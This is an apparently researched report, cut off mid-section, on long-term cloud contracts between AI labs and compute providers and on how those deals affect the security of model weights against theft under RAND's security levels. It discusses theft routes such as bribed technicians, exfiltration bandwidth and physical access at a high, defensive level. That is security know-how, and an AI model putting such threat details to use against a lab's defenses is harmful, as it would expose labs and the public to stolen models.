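# Long-term cloud contracts between AI labs and their compute providers, and the security of model weights

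## What a lab hands over when it rents computing power, and how weight security is graded

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run them mostly on other companies' machines. These frontier labs sign contracts, often for many years, with the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, in these deals, Oracle), and with specialist GPU clouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. The provider supplies the machines and usually guards and repairs them. This matters for security because a lab has to put its most valuable asset, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), on those machines to use it.

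### Model weights

Those numbers are the model's weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well, and the finished values hold what the model has learned. A chip needs the weights in its memory to produce each word, because it calculates the word by combining them with the incoming text. It also needs them there during training, because every step reads the old values and writes new ones. Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but chips ordinarily calculate with unencrypted numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for tamper protection around the cores and memory of AI chips because data there is unencrypted during computation. A lab with millions of users keeps many copies of the weights loaded in chip memory at once.

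*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from the US research nonprofit RAND Corporation, explains that theft is attractive because a thief with the weights avoids the cost of training. That cost was a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough chips, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

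The lab also cannot take the copy back. It can suspend a customer who misuses its online service, but it cannot shut off a model running on a machine it doesn't control, and anyone who has the file can share it further. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Large models are harder to steal. Frontier models run to terabytes, and the think tank IAPS notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorize that much or pass it on in conversation. One defense RAND suggests is a server that sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak. A thief may not need the full terabyte, since a version stored with less precise numbers, or only part of the model, could still work well. RAND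 therefore advises labs to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. With a tenfold reduction, the leak would still take more than 28 years. But the limit applies only to data sent over the network, so it wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. In a rented data center, the people nearest the disks work for the provider.

### The layers of a data center

A data center can be described as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the site, which includes the building, its power and cooling, and its fences, guards and badge readers. The servers come next, with their chips, disks and firmware (the built-in code that runs first when a machine starts). The third layer is the network, the cables and switches that connect the chips to one another, to storage and to the outside world. The operating software runs above the network and often includes a hypervisor, a program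 that divides one physical server among several customers. The top layer is the lab's code and the lab's rules about which employees may access the weights.

Each layer relies on the ones beneath it. A password check in the lab's code gives little protection if someone has altered the operating system, and an operating system has few ways to detect a probe that a technician has clipped to the circuit board.

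Cloud companies and their customers usually divide the work along this stack, under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider guards the site, replaces failed parts, updates firmware and runs the physical network. The customer manages its accounts, permissions, encryption keys and programs. The exact split depends on the product. With an ordinary virtual machine, the provider manages the hypervisor and the customer manages the operating system inside its share of the server. In a bare-metal rental, the lab gets whole physical servers without the provider's virtualization layer and runs its own software on them. With a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock, through which the provider's customers use a lab's model, the provider also operates much of the software. Whatever the product, the guards and repair crew normally answer to the provider or to the landlord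 it leases the building from.

This split determines who has to fix a fault, but it gives the customer little power to inspect the parts the provider runs. Most cloud customers never inspect the data center and rely on certificates from outside auditors.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also defines the scale usually used to grade how well a lab protects its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. It then described five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop the third class and anything weaker. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

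| Level | Strongest attacker | Site | Hardware and storage | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some skill; days; up to $1,000 | A standard cloud provider's guarded data center | Best-effort encryption; a log of access to the weights | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | One capable professional; weeks; up to $10,000 | Entry for authorized people only; a visitor log | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; keys in a management system | Regular training; responders on call day and night |
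| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals; months; up to $1 million. Also insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | No sharing of machines with other organizations; interfaces that resist copying | Background checks for all; screening every six months for those with access |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists; a year; up to $10 million; state resources | A separate room at least; no way in for one person, or two, without further approval | Physical caps on outgoing data; chips that protect data in use, even from physical attack | Checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff; a security team of about 100 |
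| SL5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion | Armed guards; nobody alone with the machines; frequent device inspections | A completely isolated network, or purpose-built tamperproof devices | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

RAND says systems at its first four security levels "can likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop. For SL5, the highest level, it requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. Labs also use their own grades. Anthropic's ASL-3, for example, is meant to stop most attackers but not states that specifically target the company.

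Renting helps at the two lowest security levels. RAND counts storage in a standard cloud provider's data center as meeting SL2's requirement for guards and controlled entry, and notes that organizations gain various protections just by using modern cloud platforms. A small lab would be unlikely to do better in its own building.

At SL3, a lab that uses a cloud should have a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government workloads, as opposed to standard AWS. The lab itself or a high-end security firm should handle physical security, rather than the building's owner. It is unclear whether a hyperscaler that owns its building and employs excellent guards would meet this requirement. Any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security commensurate with the lab's own. RAND also rules out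 access to the weights for any third-party service, which is compatible with cloud storage only if holding a machine does not count as access to the weights on it.

Most of the new requirements at SL4 apply to layers that the provider controls. The weights need a physically separate setup, with cables or other hardware that limit total outflow to a small share of the model's size, such as 5 percent a year. SL4 also requires confidential computing, hardware that encrypts and isolates data in use so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet the isolation requirements, though a more "boutique" service might. At SL5, every copy of the weights must be kept either in a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, or in a sealed device that answers queries and cannot output its weights.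 RAND knew of no existing device of that kind.

RAND stressed that spending on one defense does not make up for a hole in another. The clearest example is staff who can be bribed or persuaded to help an attacker. RAND's experts put the chance that such an approach would bring an attacker closer to the weights at 60 to 80 percent for the most capable attackers in the SL3 class, and above 80 percent for the top state operations. Those estimates assume a target with only SL1 defenses, so they overstate the danger to a well-run lab, but they suggest why a lab should include its provider's technicians in its threat model.

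RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to carry out themselves. A lab can order the security checkpoints, sweeps and low-bandwidth cables in a building it owns, but in a rented one it has to get the provider to agree to them and then find a way to check that they are in place.

Experts disagree about how much of this is necessary. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Above that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as a rough calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard, so a statement that a lab "is at SL3" is an expert judgment rather than a measurement.

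### How long the higher levels take

In 2024 RAND judged that labs could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them. These included gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams to attack the defenses. Measures against the most capable attackers might take much longer, for example five years. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national program to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The program would cover hardware, software, personnel and facilities together.

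Two publications from 2026 update earlier accounts of SL5. The first, by Thiergart and colleagues, is draft version 0.1 of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier labs and data center operators. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding to. The standard is mainly meant for a lab close to automating AI research, which OpenAI has said it expects by 2028. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because labs cannot change these at short notice.

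Its requirements would change a rented data center a good deal. Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in an enclave with no connection to outside networks, inside a single building that follows US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Only people with the highest of five private clearance levels could enter without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. A provider's repair technician would need that clearance or an escort. A lab that spread one model across several providers would need an enclave at each site. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

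The second publication, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is more optimistic. RAND says it is already possible to build SL5 facilities with proven technology, provided they only run trained models and do not train new ones. They would need limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is an engineering judgment, because detailed design and prototyping are still to come and nobody has yet operated such a facility. The 2024 view of SL5 still largely applies to a lab that runs a public chat service and releases a new model every few months.

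Formal standards for the middle levels are at an earlier stage. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, existing data center standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the stray signals from equipment that a spy can record. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to fill the gap with a first public draft of its own analysis, which includes basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A NIST workshop agenda (2026) also lists a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to research know-how, but the 2024 levels are still the common vocabulary for weights.

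Five years from RAND's report is 2029, when a long commitment signed in 2026 may well still be in force. If a lab cannot add thick walls, separate rooms and tamperproof chips later, much of its security for the end of the decade depends on what it asks its providers to build now. Which security level can a lab reach when another company controls the site, the servers and the network?

No single kind of evidence is enough to answer that. Deal announcements give sums and dates but rarely mention security, and companies redact parts of the contracts they publish. Technical documents describe how a system should work, and the labs have the most reason to describe themselves as secure. Reasoning from physical access can show that an attack is possible but not that it is likely, and researchers run hardware experiments on a test bench. Breaches and audits give the best evidence of what happens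 in practice, but they cover only what someone found and disclosed. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

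## The record of deals: from one exclusive cloud to many long commitments

A lab's chances of getting better security from its provider depend partly on how easily it could switch to another. OpenAI bought from one cloud company in 2019 and now buys from at least five. Anthropic buys from more than five. Both have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, mostly for terms of three to ten years. The main public sources for these deals are the companies' own announcements and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

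### OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its "exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). The two companies planned to develop supercomputers together within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Their joint press release mentions building "secure, trustworthy and ethical AI" (Microsoft, 2019), which describes the intended product rather than the protection of a data center. Exclusivity helped security in one way, because OpenAI had only one outside company to vet, but it also left OpenAI with no other cloud provider if Microsoft turned down a request.

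In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before buying it from anyone else (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI could therefore produce its newest weights outside Microsoft's buildings. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' programs send requests to its models, stayed exclusive to Azure. Microsoft said that this exclusivity and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would continue through 2030. OpenAI also made a new Azure commitment, which Microsoft called large without giving a figure.

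Nine months later, as OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business, the companies changed the contract again. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the reorganized company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could run its other products on any cloud, but the API would stay on Azure until artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that equals people at most tasks, was achieved. Until then, only US national security customers could use the API on other clouds.

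The October terms also cover weights explicitly. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end earlier, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The companies excluded model weights, model architecture and the code that runs the models from the research category, so the earlier end date does not apply to them. But a model that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research counts as research, which may include some of its most advanced systems while they stay in-house. These terms concern the legal right to use the weights, which is separate from who holds a copy.

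The third change came in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products from any cloud. Microsoft remained its "primary cloud partner", and new products would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. The license through 2032 became non-exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap.

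By then OpenAI had already made promises that were hard to reconcile with the old terms. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* presents the April amendment as resolving this conflict. The analyst Foley (2026) takes a similar view in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal, took no legal action, and then formally approved what OpenAI was already doing.

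### OpenAI's other suppliers

In February 2026, OpenAI and AWS added $100 billion over eight years to their existing $38 billion agreement. Foley reports that OpenAI plans to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The industry measures large data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had also agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud.

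OpenAI's largest announced deal is with Oracle. OpenAI said in September 2025 that this agreement, for up to 4.5 gigawatts, was worth more than $300 billion over five years. The same month, CoreWeave said its contracts with OpenAI were worth a total of about $22.4 billion. The two companies had enlarged their original $11.9 billion deal twice since March.

Headline values like these can mislead because, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, such announcements left open whether a figure was a minimum the lab had to pay or a limit on what it could buy. The difference matters for lock-in, since a lab can leave a limit unused at no cost. The prospectus settles the question for Anthropic's largest contracts, but the announcements leave it open for OpenAI's deals.

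### Anthropic's many providers

Anthropic has never relied on one cloud to the same degree, although it called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a funding announcement of May 2026, published by the investor GIC (2026). It also listed recent agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, 5 gigawatts of TPUs (Google's AI chips) from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to chips at two SpaceX sites. By then, its Claude models were available on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

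*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) summarizes the minimum amounts Anthropic must spend with those three companies, as listed in an amended prospectus of November 2, 2026. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by the middle of 2033. In the original October filing, the Google minimum was about $114.5 billion. Anthropic and Google amended their contract repeatedly between March and October, so the terms of even a seven-year agreement can be out of date within months.

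SpaceX is the most unusual supplier because it owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Early in May 2026 Anthropic arranged to use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed an expanded deal, priced at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October further agreements had raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion.

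The expanded deal includes capacity at Colossus II. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic therefore keeps copies of Claude's weights on the premises of a direct competitor, which owns both the building and the chips.

Anthropic also buys from smaller companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, mentions Nscale and Lambda, two specialist GPU clouds. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, best known for speeding up websites, and has a deal of undisclosed size with CoreWeave.

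Press reports give very different totals for these commitments. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud commitments in the October filing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, because she includes an estimate for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. The November amendment gives $895.4 billion for computing power and infrastructure together. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that the October filing left the overall total blank and that its separate measures overlap, so they cannot simply be added.

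Kahn's "at least" figure also appears to include the maximum Anthropic could pay SpaceX, rather than a minimum. Kahn attributes $389.9 billion of the total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. This is exactly the sum of the first three companies' minimums in the October filing and the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, of which Anthropic could end up paying far less. The sum of the three big clouds' minimums, now $276.2 billion, is a better estimate of what Anthropic owes them whatever happens.

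The table below compares the main deals. The last column lists who controls the building, often a landlord when the provider leases its space.

| Deal | Date | Size | Term | Exclusivity and exit | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Microsoft | July 2019; changes in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026 | Further $250 billion of Azure (October 2025) | License through 2032; no published term for the purchase | Exclusive at first; "primary" since April 2026 | Microsoft or its landlords |
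| OpenAI–Oracle | July 2025 | Over $300 billion; up to 4.5 gigawatts | Five years | Non-exclusive | Oracle or its landlords |
| OpenAI–CoreWeave | March 2025; larger in May and September | About $22.4 billion | About five years for the first contract | Non-exclusive | CoreWeave or its landlords |
| OpenAI–Amazon | November 2025; larger in February 2026 | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Eight years for the expansion | AWS is the only outside distributor of Frontier | Amazon |
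| Anthropic–Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | "Primary" provider; exit only for a serious breach | Amazon |
| Anthropic–Google | March 2026; changes through October | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Non-exclusive; exit only for a serious breach | Google |
| Anthropic–Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Non-exclusive; exit for a serious breach or, in part, for late delivery | Microsoft or its landlords |
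| Anthropic–SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Non-exclusive; either side may leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX |
| Anthropic–Akamai | 2026 | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic–CoreWeave | 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | CoreWeave or its landlords |
| Anthropic–Broadcom (chip leases) | 2026 | $161.2 billion | Five years | Not public | Partners that run sites for Anthropic |

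Even a contract with a hyperscaler may involve a third company. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the AI chip capacity it rents from other firms was arriving late. A lab that signs with Microsoft could therefore have its weights on machines that Microsoft rents and another company's staff repair. There is no public information on how often this happens.

### Paying for capacity whether or not the lab uses it

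Take-or-pay terms bind a lab to its provider most firmly, because the customer must pay for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has agreed to minimum spending with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the provider seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

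If Anthropic lost confidence in Amazon's data center security, it could move its weights out, because it has promised to pay Amazon rather than to keep anything there. But it would still owe the minimum, which averages about $11 billion a year by Sean's calculation, and it would have to pay someone else for replacement machines. It could leave without paying only if the security failure counted as a serious breach, which depends on the exact wording of the contract.

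Anthropic could probably survive such a bill. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had to pay $69.8 billion over the following 12 months under all its commitments. A smaller lab with the same kind of contract would have less choice.

The SpaceX agreements look much easier to leave. According to Zinner, Anthropic cannot cancel before January 2027 in one case and March 2027 in another, but after that either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic if it comes to distrust the site. But SpaceX could also take the capacity back for its own models, at a time when Anthropic expects to be paying it about $3.1 billion a month.

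### Scarce capacity

The right to end a contract early is of little use to a lab that can't find computing power elsewhere. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months before the machines become available. A lab that gave SpaceX 90 days' notice could therefore wait a year or more for replacement machines, unless it had spare capacity elsewhere. In the meantime, it would have to serve fewer customers or delay training.

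Scarcity also affects which sites a lab accepts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* says Anthropic "scrambled" for capacity after demand for its coding and office products took it by surprise. The SpaceX machines began to come online in May and June 2026, within weeks of the first announcement. Although Anthropic may well have inspected the site before signing, a few weeks is too short to build separate rooms or to vet a provider's workforce to RAND's SL4 standard. A lab that needs chips this quickly therefore has to accept most of the building as it is.

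Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any single supplier by writing software that assigns work to four families of chips across its clouds. Forlini reports that this took years of investment. The software lets Anthropic shift work if one provider fails or raises its prices, which gives it some bargaining power. It also makes the weights harder to secure, because a model that can run on any of these clouds needs copies of its weights at many sites, guarded by several companies. If a thief needs only one copy, the risk of theft depends mostly on the least secure site.

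It is unclear whether using one provider or many is safer. A lab with one provider can concentrate its inspectors and security budget there, but it cannot credibly threaten to leave. Adding providers makes that threat credible but gives the lab more sites to inspect. The deals suggest that labs added providers mainly because no single company could supply enough computing capacity, rather than for these security reasons.

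### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

Providers also invest in the labs. In an April 2026 agreement, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and promised up to $15 billion more. That money comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial contracts. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more through 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed its use of Amazon's data centers because of a security concern, it could miss a milestone and lose access to some of Amazon's money while also paying for idle machines.

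Broadcom's financing is even more closely linked to hardware. The company will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash, and that the interest rate rises to 13 percent for notes issued during a "breach period" under the contract.

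These investors have little formal control over Anthropic. "Strategic business partners" mainly hold its Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, unless the investor waives the cap. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, a much larger share.

A provider with a large stake in a lab also has a reason to guard its weights well. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. If Anthropic's weights leaked and competitors could run Claude for the price of the chips, Amazon could lose far more on its shares than it would save by employing fewer guards. This argument seems fairly strong for Amazon and Google as companies, but weaker for a single technician,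 who owns little or none of the stake and whom an attacker might bribe.

The providers also compete with the labs. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, shows that all three companies own a stake in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models to their own cloud customers and offer competing models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn about its operations and computing needs in ways that "could inform their competitive strategies". These are commercial worries about supply and business information. A hyperscaler that copied a customer's weights would risk its whole cloud business, so theft by the provider itself seems a much smaller danger than theft by an outsider or a dishonest employee who gets in through the provider.

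### Lenders and 20-year commitments

Lenders help finance the data centers behind many of these contracts. A developer can borrow to build one because a lab has promised to rent it for years, which Global Data Center Hub compares to a shopping mall developer borrowing against a store chain's signed lease. It found that, as of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in those six months.

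Some of the commitments for power and buildings last 20 years. They include take-or-pay terms, and Anthropic bears fuel costs without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's contract to buy power. A gas plant built for one site has few other possible customers, so whoever finances it depends on the lab to keep paying for two decades.

This gives a lab more power to demand better security before it signs, and less after the loan closes. The developer cannot borrow until the lab signs, so the lab could ask for a second checkpoint or a separate room while the building is still being designed, when such changes are cheapest. After the loan closes, the developer has a budget and a schedule to keep, and the lender has reason to resist anything that could interrupt rent payments. The lab may still get its changes, but it will probably have to pay for them.

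The different lengths of the commitments also affect security. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, so the next lease could bring new chips that better protect data in use. A data center with a 20-year contract signed in 2026 would serve until 2046, so its walls and entrances would affect the site's security for several generations of hardware.

A lab's bargaining power also depends on the provider's size. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal between 1.5 and 4.1 percent of revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but 39 percent at Akamai and about 23 times current revenue at Nscale. A company in Nscale's position has a strong reason to agree to what Anthropic asks, although it may have less experience defending against state attackers. The hyperscalers have that experience but depend much less on any one customer.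 OpenAI is a partial exception, because it accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, according to Foley.

### How often the terms changed, and why

Labs and their providers keep rewriting their contracts, even though the commitments look firm. Microsoft and OpenAI published three sets of changes in 15 months, and some terms ended much sooner than the companies had said they would. In January 2025 Microsoft expected OpenAI's API to stay exclusive to Azure through 2030. In October the companies tied that exclusivity to the arrival of AGI, and by the end of April 2026 they had dropped it. Anthropic's contract with Google and its agreements with SpaceX also changed several times within a year.

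As the contracts changed, exclusivity mostly weakened and promised spending grew. OpenAI made a large new Azure commitment in January 2025 and another of $250 billion that October, and both times Microsoft gave up some of its control over where OpenAI could run its models. In April 2026 OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue in return for more of that freedom. None of the published changes reduced the capacity that a lab had promised to buy. The evidence therefore shows that a growing lab can renegotiate where it runs its models in return for money, but not that a lab in financial trouble could get out of its minimum payments.

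A lab could use these negotiations to get better guards or stricter vetting of technicians, and a provider that wants another $100 billion order would presumably listen. But neither side has publicly cited protecting the weights as a reason for changing a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI said the April 2026 amendment was meant to provide flexibility, certainty and simplicity. Their October 2025 announcement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models after AGI, but these concern what the models may do, and its exception for national security customers concerns which cloud a government may use. In April 2026 the companies also mentioned cybersecurity, as a field in which they plan to apply AI together.

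This silence is weak evidence about the contracts themselves, because companies write announcements for customers and investors, and describing security measures in detail would help attackers. OpenAI may have asked Microsoft for stronger protection in each of these rounds. But the companies' public reasons suggest that capacity and money drove the negotiations, and that security was at most secondary. The risks Anthropic describes to investors show a similar pattern. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among Anthropic's China-related risks, but according to Forlini, the company's warnings about depending on cloud companies concern supply and competition.

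### Leased chips and sites of a lab's own

Both labs have begun to move some of their computing out of the hyperscalers' clouds. In January 2025, OpenAI got Microsoft's permission to build additional capacity. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that serve only Anthropic, rather than renting a finished cloud service. It commits to a building before choosing the chips, so a site it leases today can take whichever chips are available when construction ends. The first of these sites opened in 2026.

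Forlini describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centers, which is only partly accurate because Anthropic owns neither the buildings nor most of the machines. Its partners find the land, power and buildings and then manage the data centers, so another company's employees still do much of the daily work. Anthropic names Fluidstack, a specialist GPU cloud, as a provider of both development and operations. Most of the chips are leased from Broadcom, whose equipment leases total $161.2 billion.

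Even so, the arrangement could improve security in ways an ordinary cloud contract does not. A building with a single tenant satisfies RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organizations, and it keeps other customers' staff and equipment off the site. Because Anthropic commits before construction ends, it can also influence the design. It could, for instance, insist on its own guards, as RAND advises at SL3, though there is no public information on whether it has.

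A dedicated site could also turn out less secure than a standard AWS region if Anthropic relies on the operator's ordinary practices instead of taking over much of the security work itself. A hyperscaler has spent many years building security teams and procedures, and it spreads their cost over thousands of customers. A younger operator has to build them while also constructing data centers quickly.

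Anthropic again gives commercial reasons. It wants to depend less on competitors and expects "long-term economic advantages". It also expects such sites to make up a growing share of its investment in computing. If that happens, the labs' security will depend more on their contracts with developers and less on what Amazon and Google already do.

### Gaps in the public record

Nobody outside these companies can fully map where a lab's weights might be. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator that year. It identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in only four. Akamai disclosed its $11.6 billion deal because of its size, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. CoreWeave's deal appears in its press materials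 but in neither company's filings. Alphabet refers to its very large customer only as "a private company", and SpaceX has used the label "Customer B".

These omissions can be legal, because companies have to disclose what is important to investors, and a $10 billion contract may not be important to a company as large as Alphabet. But a small contract can matter as much for security as a large one, because a thief who copied the weights from a small provider would have the same model as one who copied them from Amazon.

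Rijo's inventory of the exhibits to Anthropic's October filing includes financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and a chip lease, but no contract for cloud services with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements that it filed, including chip prices and the capacity milestones behind Amazon's financing. It did so under a rule that lets a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors.

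## What the published contracts say about security

Most contracts between AI labs and their providers are secret, but the main text of one is public. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, sets the general terms on which OpenAI rents CoreWeave's servers. Separate order forms set the quantities and prices. When CoreWeave filed the agreement with the US securities regulator, it blacked out some passages and left out the text of the exhibits, including Exhibit E, which contains the detailed security standards.

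The agreement covers bare-metal rental. Its public text does not use the term "model weights", but weights fall under "Processed Customer Data", which includes every file OpenAI uploads to the servers or creates there.

### Who has to protect the weights

Clause 4(b) makes OpenAI "solely responsible" for securing its software environment and its data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes a security incident by breaching the agreed security standards. The clause overrides any conflicting part of the agreement.

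The security standards govern how CoreWeave runs its buildings and largely determine who bears the loss if the weights leak. If an attacker took over a server through a previously unknown firmware flaw, and CoreWeave had followed the standards, responsibility would fall on OpenAI, even though the part that failed belonged to CoreWeave.

CoreWeave separately promises not to access, use or share OpenAI's data except to obey the law, and not to reverse engineer the data or copy it for anyone else. The contract makes exceptions for development work that both companies agree on, and parts of these exceptions are redacted. Such promises do little to stop a technician who has taken a bribe.

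A government could also order CoreWeave to hand over the weights. Clause 4(a) allows CoreWeave to comply with a subpoena, a police demand or a binding order from a regulator that oversees it, but only as far as the law requires. CoreWeave must give OpenAI written notice first and help OpenAI seek a protective order from a court. A similar clause on confidential information requires notice only where the law permits it. That is more realistic, because some orders forbid the recipient to tell anyone. If OpenAI encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys to itself, CoreWeave could hand over only unreadable files. Weights loaded in a chip's memory are harder to protect this way.

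### SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as the minimum

Clause 4(g) sets the minimum level of security in the public text. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as it protects its own data and other companies'. It must also keep up with the industry standards for cloud companies selling similar services in the same places. The agreement gives "SOC2, ISO" as examples but does not explain either.

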